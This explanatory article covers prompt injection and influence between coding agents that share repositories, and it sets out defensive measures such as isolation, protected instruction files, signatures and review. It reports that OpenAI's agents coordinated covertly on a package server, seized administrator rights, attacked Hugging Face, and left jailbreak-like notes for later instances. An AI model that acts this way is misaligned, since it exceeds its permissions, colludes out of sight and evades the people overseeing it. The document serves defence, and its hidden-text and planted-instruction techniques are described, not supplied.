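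Projects reject a large share of the pull requests that agents submit. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that popular repositories merged 6,774 (61%) of 11,048 closed agent pull requests. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes by four agents.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most rejected agent pull requests had lost their reviewers' attention, duplicated other work or failed automated tests, so these rejections should not be read as caught faults. Projects also merged larger changes less often. This may protect them somewhat from changes that are hard to review, but a planted instruction can be a single line.

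It is less clear how many merged changes a person has looked at. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most agent pull requests in the AIDev data got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell in its sample from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for human pull requests.

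The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the results depend on whether that developer counts as the author or as an independent reviewer. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if the developer counts as independent, and less if not.

Some reviewers put extra effort into AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny, or just code that needed more corrections.

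### Text that looks different to people and machines

A careful reviewer can still approve harmful code if the screen displays it differently from how the computer reads it. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) demonstrated this in 12 programming languages, using code that looked harmless to a person but had a different meaning for a compiler, the program that turns source code into software that can run.

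Forges responded by making such text visible. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a warning on files that contain these characters, and Atlassian's Bitbucket highlights them. In May 2025 GitHub (2025) added a warning for hidden text in general, which it says can be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI". *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five models and found that they sometimes followed instructions invisible to people, and did so far more often when they had tools.

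The warnings don't cover everything. daniel.haxx.se's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) describes a test at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. A contributor submitted a cleanup of some scripts that included one look-alike character, and no reviewer or automated check caught it. The project then added an automated check for unexpected characters, and GitHub said it was working on a fix. Such a check suits this problem better than a human reviewer because it compares the stored characters with a list, so neither their appearance nor persuasive text can affect the result.

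### How well AI reviewers do

AI reviewers can keep up with the volume, and they are improving quickly. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewers weren't told about the bugs. The best model available in February 2026 identified the bug in its top five comments in 47.7% of cases, and by July a newer model, Claude Opus 5, did so in 71.9%. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

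Half of these bugs had come up in the original human review, and people had found the other half only after merging. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the ones that people had missed. Together, people and the model would therefore have caught

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821

or about 82%. The test includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, so the true share may be lower.

AI reviewers have some of the same weaknesses as people. They did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of files. Their odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when it required knowledge of the rest of the project. They scored up to 25.5% lower on another 800 changes from one large company's private code, where more of the bugs required such knowledge. AI reviewers also did worse on bug fixes than on other changes, whereas the human reviewers in Paul's study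 were more likely to notice a security flaw in a bug fix.

Other tests give lower figures. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), AI reviewers raised only about 40% of the issues that people had raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older models, some of which were given only the changed lines, and the best found about a third of the known defects. It also tested a commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, whose comments were useful 78% of the time but which found just 8.1% of the defects. A team that judged this reviewer by whether its comments were sensible would trust it far too much.

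False alarm rates vary just as widely. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own review tool with others. With two of the models tested, Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the known issues, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched a known issue. OpenCodeReview's tool found fewer of the issues, 12% to 20%, but 25% to 38% of its comments matched. Some of the unmatched comments may have been correct, since the list of known issues was probably incomplete, but someone still has to read them all.

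These tests mostly used ordinary bugs, and a reviewer's success with those doesn't show how it would handle text written to influence it. The evidence on that is mixed. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) cites a study of eight models in which comments describing code as safe had no significant overall effect on detection, though they caused 28 individual misses. It also cites a demonstration that planted instructions can redirect AI reviewers. Yang and colleagues saw a few cases, with no attacker involved, in which AI reviewers accepted an author's description of code that did something else.

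An AI reviewer filters text for the other agents, but it also reads unreviewed text itself. It may also share the author's blind spots if both run on the same model. It can still be useful, since models can often recognize flaws in code they have just written when asked. Pereira and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to assist people rather than to decide what gets merged. Yang and colleagues would allow fully automatic review only for small, low-stakes changes.

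### Four injections and twenty false alarms

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms if injections are rare. In a hypothetical example, 5 of 1,000 changes carry an injection, and a reviewer catches 80% of injections and wrongly flags 2% of harmless changes. The reviewer would flag about 24 changes, and about 20 of them would be harmless.

- Injections caught: 5 × 0.8 = 4
- Injections missed: 1
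- False alarms: 995 × 0.02 = 19.9, or about 20

The reviewer raises about 24 flags, of which only 4 are real injections. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, all 24 take four hours, compared with about 167 hours to check all 1,000 changes at the same pace. But the person sees five false alarms for every injection and may start to dismiss flags without much thought.

Reducing false alarms would help with this more than catching the last injection. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless changes instead of 2%, it would raise about two false alarms per 1,000 changes, and two flags in three would be real. Adding a second reviewer with the original error rates would reduce missed injections to an average of 0.2 per 1,000 changes, but there would be about 39 false alarms. This assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes, which may not be true of two copies of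 one model.

Five in 1,000 is also a very high rate of attacks. At the rate Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, about one attack per 3.3 million items, the same reviewer would raise about 66,000 false alarms for each attack it reviewed. An operator can't run this reviewer on everything, but it could make sense for the few files that every agent loads, or after someone has found an injection in the repository.

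### The case for review

As in the outbreak example, review doesn't have to be perfect to stop an injection from spreading. It also controls what the company merges, which is where an injection can reach the most agents. Every later clone contains whatever was merged, whereas a comment on a rejected pull request reaches only agents that happen to read it.

A human reviewer can also know things that no agent does. In the example, the reviewer rejected the change because of two customers the repository didn't mention. A scan for suspicious text would not have caught the comment about the old date format, because the comment contained no attack.

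Review also leaves a record. GitHub stores the exact set of changes that a reviewer approved, and it can cancel the approval if someone adds to them. If a bad instruction turns up in AGENTS.md, the company can find the change that introduced it, see who approved that change, remove the instruction and check what agents have done since. OpenAI had nothing like this for the notes on its package server.

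But the record doesn't show who read a text before the decision. The example company would have to search the agents' transcripts to find out which agents had picked up the false claim about the date format by 14:00.

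## Ways to separate agents that work on the same code

Instead of searching transcripts after every mistake, an operator can try to prevent one agent's text from influencing the others. Each available measure makes one of the three premises false, at least for some agents. The measures keep agents from reading what others write (premise 1), make agents less likely to act on it (premise 2), or check the text before it arrives (premise 3). Most of them also reduce the coordination that was the reason for putting the agents on the same code.

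### Separate copies and one-way flow

The most direct measure against premise 1 is to give each agent its own repository. At the example company, the bug-fixing agent would push to one repository and the documentation agent to another, and neither could open the other's. A person or a program would copy only approved changes between them. The forge enforces the permissions, so this separation doesn't depend on how well a model resists being influenced by what it reads.

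The company can also copy only the changed files through the gate, so that the other agents never see the branch names, commit messages and discussions that came with them. Withholding this history may do less harm than one would expect. In experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, agents that took over another agent's code overwrote that agent's edits twice as often when they also received its history. But the files still influence whoever reads them, and a page with a missing security check would pass the gate.

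The reviewing agent doesn't fit this arrangement well, because it has to read changes before anyone has approved them. The company could let it read both repositories and send its comments to the person who approves changes. That person would forward the useful ones, so every exchange would have to wait for them to read the comments.

One-way flow is less strict. The documentation agent receives every merged change to the code but writes the manual in a repository that the other two agents can't read, so it can't influence them, though they can still influence it. In Mediratta's tests, agents did far better when the second started from the first one's finished code than when they worked unaware of each other, so one-way flow can preserve much of the benefit of sharing code. The company loses any useful information that the documentation agent would have passed back. If that agent notices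 that the invoice page uses the wrong tax rate, it has to tell a person, because the bug-fixing agent can't read its notes.

### Package servers, credentials and leftover files

Agents with separate repositories may still share a package server. Making the server read-only stops them from leaving notes there, but only if the restriction covers every kind of request. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board by creating folders, which the restrictions of early July had not prevented. Downloads can also leave traces if the server fetches packages on demand and lets agents see what others have fetched. Installing a fixed set of packages before the agents start avoids both problems, but an agent that needs another package then has to stop and ask for it.

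Separate credentials let the operator give each agent narrower permissions, see which agent wrote what, and cut off one agent without stopping the rest, but they don't close any path between agents by themselves. OpenAI explains in its technical report that many of its research workloads shared one package server credential by design, and that agents used it in June to obtain administrator rights. Separate credentials would have made it easier to trace the agents responsible, but would not have fixed the underlying flaw. They add some administrative work but barely hinder coordination between agents.

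Clearing shared state between runs means deleting containers, caches and uploaded files so that nothing carries over to the next session. To do this, the operator has to know about everything that persists. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves*, describes a case OpenAI disclosed in September. When a long task no longer fit in the context window, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. In one training run, OpenAI found 27 summaries containing text that resembled a jailbreak, an attempt to persuade a model to break its rules. An operator who cleared the context window but kept the summary would have passed these instructions on.

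Clearing everything between sessions would have ruined Carlini's compiler project, where each session relied on notes from earlier ones. It makes more sense for tests or for a fresh second opinion.

The table applies these measures to the example company, whose three agents form six pairs if each direction counts separately.

| Measure | What it closes | What stays open | What the company loses |
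|---|---|---|---|
| Separate repositories with a gate | Unapproved text between the bug-fixing and documentation agents, and unfiltered review comments | Approved changes, and everything the reviewing agent reads | Quick exchanges |
| One-way flow to the documentation agent | The documentation agent's influence on the other two | The other four pairs | Its reports of errors, and automatic review of the manual |
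| Read-only package server | Notes on that server, for all six pairs | All six pairs through the repository | The ability to add packages during a task |
| Separate credentials | Nothing, until the company also narrows permissions | All six pairs | Some staff time |
| Clearing state between runs | Leftovers from earlier sessions outside the repository | The repository, and agents that run at the same time | Saved notes and faster starts |

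Agents that share no storage may still run on the same machine. In an OpenAI test that Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026, agents asked to get around their isolation exchanged data through shared hardware, without sharing files. If agents can leave each other whole paragraphs in a repository, their operator has more obvious channels to close before this one.

### Instruction files that agents can't edit

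An agent that has to read other agents' text can still treat some of it as less authoritative. The easiest place to start is the instruction file, AGENTS.md, which agents load automatically and often follow. The company can use the forge's rules for protected files to require a person's approval for any change to it. The company also has to make sure that an agent working on an unmerged branch loads the approved version, since the branch may contain an edited one.

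A sandbox can add a second barrier. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs commands within file and network limits that the user controls. Such limits can make a file read-only for an agent's commands, but they don't control what happens on the forge. The settings that an agent's software loads at startup should also be read-only, because the Miasma worm used them to launch itself.

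In the AgentWorm experiments, a read-only AGENTS.md would have prevented everything that Zhang and colleagues counted as an infection, but the planted text might have survived in another file that agents read.

A protected file also gives the operator a reliable way to correct habits that agents pick up from existing code. In experiments by Zhu, Xu and colleagues, a specific rule in the instruction file almost always overrode the surrounding examples. The main drawback is that agents can no longer record what they learn about a project on their own. The documentation agent would have to propose its line about dates and wait for approval, which may be tiresome for a company whose agents often learn something useful.

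### What a signature proves

Verifying who wrote each piece of text would make it harder for anyone to pose as the reviewing agent or the lead developer. Git supports this with signed commits, which work like the signed messages on OpenAI's second board. GitHub signs commits by its own coding agent, marks them as "Verified", and lists the person who requested the work as co-author.

A valid signature proves that someone with the author's secret key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that anyone should follow its instructions. If the reviewing agent signs a request for the customer database's password, the bug-fixing agent should refuse even though the signature is genuine. Similarly, a signature would not have given the agent that wrote "GO" on OpenAI's message board any more authority to permit an attack on Hugging Face.

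The signer may also be repeating someone else's words. If a stranger plants an instruction in an issue and the bug-fixing agent includes it in a commit message, the commit carries the agent's valid signature and doesn't name the stranger.

To be useful, a signature needs a second record in which the operator lists what each author may request. For example, the reviewing agent may request tests and corrections, but only the lead developer may request a release. Ideally, software outside the model enforces this list by refusing to carry out a release that the lead developer hasn't requested. Just telling the model who wrote each passage is weaker, because a model may go by the text's style and ignore its label, as Ye and colleagues found.

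Checking who wrote each piece of text barely hinders coordination, as long as agents may still read unsigned text as information. If they had to ignore it, an agent fixing a bug could no longer use a customer's complaint or the output of a test.

### Training models to distrust unauthorized instructions

The operator can't list every request in advance, so the model's own judgment still matters. After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with. In August, it was building training environments to teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions, and to stay within their task and permissions when other agents try to persuade them to exceed these limits or when they find exposed passwords. It also wants models to stop safely when a task is impossible, which could help indirectly because many agents had turned to the board when stuck.

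OpenAI described this training as work in progress, so the evidence for it is still thin. In an encouraging related result from ExploitGym, OpenAI found that a model's rate of attacks on the infrastructure around it could be more than 100 times lower with the system prompt and software of OpenAI's commercial products than with the sparse prompts of its research tests. But a model that avoids such attacks could still follow a peer's request to skip a test.

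Too much distrust also causes problems. A bug-fixing agent that questioned every review comment would be useless to the reviewing agent. Resisting an attack can also disrupt the agent's task, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 in Nakibly and Babo's replay.

No amount of this training would make premise 2 false, because code that contains no instructions would still influence the agents.

### Holding text back until someone has checked it

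To counter premise 3, the operator can keep one repository but delay what agents see of it. The software that fetches issues, comments and branches for an agent would leave out anything that a person or a filter hasn't yet approved. This would have kept the documentation agent in the earlier example from seeing the false comment about the old date format.

When the reviewing agent asks for a missing test, a person has to check at least three texts: the original change, the request and the corrected change. If each waited four hours, which is a common delay, the exchange would take 12 hours. Without the checks, agents can do it in minutes. A company could reduce the delay by letting the reviewing agent read everything immediately and holding back only what it writes, or by reserving human checks for the files that every agent loads.

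Monitoring is faster, but it usually acts after other agents have had a chance to read the text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors surfacing something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false positive before they are expected to pause the activity. Agents posted about 400 messages an hour during the first three hours of the main July board. Even so, OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

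### Narrow permissions for automated jobs

An automated job can get around a hold on unapproved comments by reading one and printing it in a log that other agents can see. It may also run code that an agent wrote, using credentials that the agent doesn't have. The operator can limit what a job may do and when it may start.

A job that sorts issues needs to attach labels, but it doesn't need passwords, a command line or permission to edit the issues. In the Gemini CLI case, permission to edit issues was enough to publish a secret. If the job can only choose one of eight labels, it can pass on at most three bits of information per issue. Limiting the output this way reduces the possible harm but doesn't remove it, because an injection could still make the job mislabel an urgent security report.

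This limit barely affects coordination, because the other agents only needed the label. Delaying the start of a job is more disruptive. If the tests don't run until a person has looked at the code, the agent has to wait for the results, unless it can run the tests in its own sandbox.

### GitHub's limits on its coding agent

GitHub combines several of these measures for its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. As of April 2026, GitHub documented the following limits:

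- Only users with write access can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else.
- The agent can push to only one branch, which is either new or belongs to the pull request where someone called it.
- It can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review. The user who requested the pull request can't approve it either.
- Automated jobs don't run on its code until a user with write access has approved them, unless the operator changes this setting.
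- GitHub removes hidden text from issues and comments before the agent receives them.
- Each commit message links to a log of the session that produced it.

Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that the agent can reach only the repository it is working in. An injection therefore can't use the agent to copy itself directly into another project, which was how AgentHopper spread.

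These limits protect better against strangers and careless changes than against influence between a company's own agents. If the reviewing agent has write access, the rule about comments doesn't block what it writes. Restricting each agent to one branch stops agents from overwriting each other's work, but not from reading each other's branches.

The filter for hidden text also removes some legitimate communication, such as the hidden notes that some projects write for their own agents. A project that switched to GitHub's agent would have to make such notes visible, which is probably good because people could read them too.

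### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who writes the untrusted content can ask the agent to find the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft, so an operator doesn't have to rely on the model to recognize the attack.

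Network isolation doesn't prevent an agent from communicating outward if the agent can still push to a repository. It can put text in a file, a commit message or a branch name, where anyone with read access can see it. If the repository is public, that includes anyone on the internet. Human review before merging doesn't prevent this, because the pushed branch is already visible. A private repository has fewer readers, but they may include automated jobs and agents with internet access.

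A group of agents can have all three abilities in the trifecta even if no single agent does. Suppose the bug-fixing agent reads customers' issues, the reviewing agent can read private server logs, and the documentation agent publishes the manual on the web. Each agent would pass a check for the trifecta on its own. But because they share a repository, a request in an issue could reach the reviewing agent, and part of a log could end up in the manual. The operator should therefore check the combined permissions of all agents that can influence each other. Here, removing the reviewing agent's access to the logs would take away one of the three abilities while still letting the agents coordinate on code.

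The trifecta concerns data theft. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) attributes the insecurity of agents like OpenClaw to a slightly different combination: untrusted inputs, autonomous action, extensibility and privileged access to the system. An agent with these properties could do other kinds of harm, such as deleting a company's files, even if it had no way to send data out.

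### What OpenAI changed after the incident

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, so premise 1 was the natural one to target. After discovering the break-ins in July, OpenAI moved all workloads in the affected research environment into small virtual machines and initially blocked all their outbound connections. It cut off their access to the package server and later removed the server from that environment. By August 18, OpenAI had also removed other shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced its systems' permanent privileges.

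Wiping the first message board had not changed the main model. This time OpenAI also stopped training and running that model and others derived from it.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Losing coordination between agents was hardly a drawback, because agents in a test of individual ability should not coordinate.

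In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving training and evaluation to offline environments. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the boundaries of those environments.

Agents that do a company's daily work are harder to separate because they need stored notes and access to shared systems. In a November 2026 account of how it runs persistent agents, OpenAI lists five components: trusted control-plane services, which manage the agents and stay outside their reach; the Codex sandbox; auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permission; agent identity, which helps establish which agent did something; and observability, which lets people follow what the agents are doing. OpenAI supervises and limits these agents while they keep working with other systems, whereas in its tests it removed the shared server.

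### Cleaning up

Reverting a commit that added a bad instruction removes the instruction from the current files but not from the repository's history. Git reverts a commit by adding a new one that undoes it, so an agent that looks through recent changes will still find the old text. By default, the new commit's message also repeats the old one's title.

A thorough cleanup takes more steps:

1. Stop the affected agents and keep a copy of the evidence where no agent can read it. OpenAI preserved the package server's storage when it took the server offline in July.
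2. Search every place where agents can write, including unmerged branches, issues, comments and job logs. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on a second package server by June 17, and in July they stored files in a user's account at an outside company.
3. Replace the credentials that the agents could use, and remove any accounts or programs they added. OpenAI found both on its package server.
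4. Delete old containers, caches, saved notes and summaries.
5. If the text is dangerous enough, rewrite the repository's history without it.
6. Check what agents have written since they read it.

Rewriting the history is disruptive because it replaces the offending commit and every later one, so all developers and agents have to discard their clones and make new ones. Anyone who makes an ordinary push from an old clone can bring the text back. The forge may also keep the old commits available through pull requests or cached pages, and the company cannot control copies that outsiders have made. Signatures on the replaced commits no longer apply, and the record of who approved what becomes harder to follow. For a misleading remark about dates, correcting the files and starting agents from a copy without history is usually enough. The agents lose the explanations in old commit messages, but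 people keep the full record.

Checking the agents' later work is probably the hardest step, because a search for the original words finds only exact copies. In the EvoMal experiments, agents' own versions of the planted tools could keep an infection going after the originals were gone. The documentation agent's draft omits the instructions for the old date format without repeating the false comment about it, so the company will notice only if someone checks what the agent deleted.
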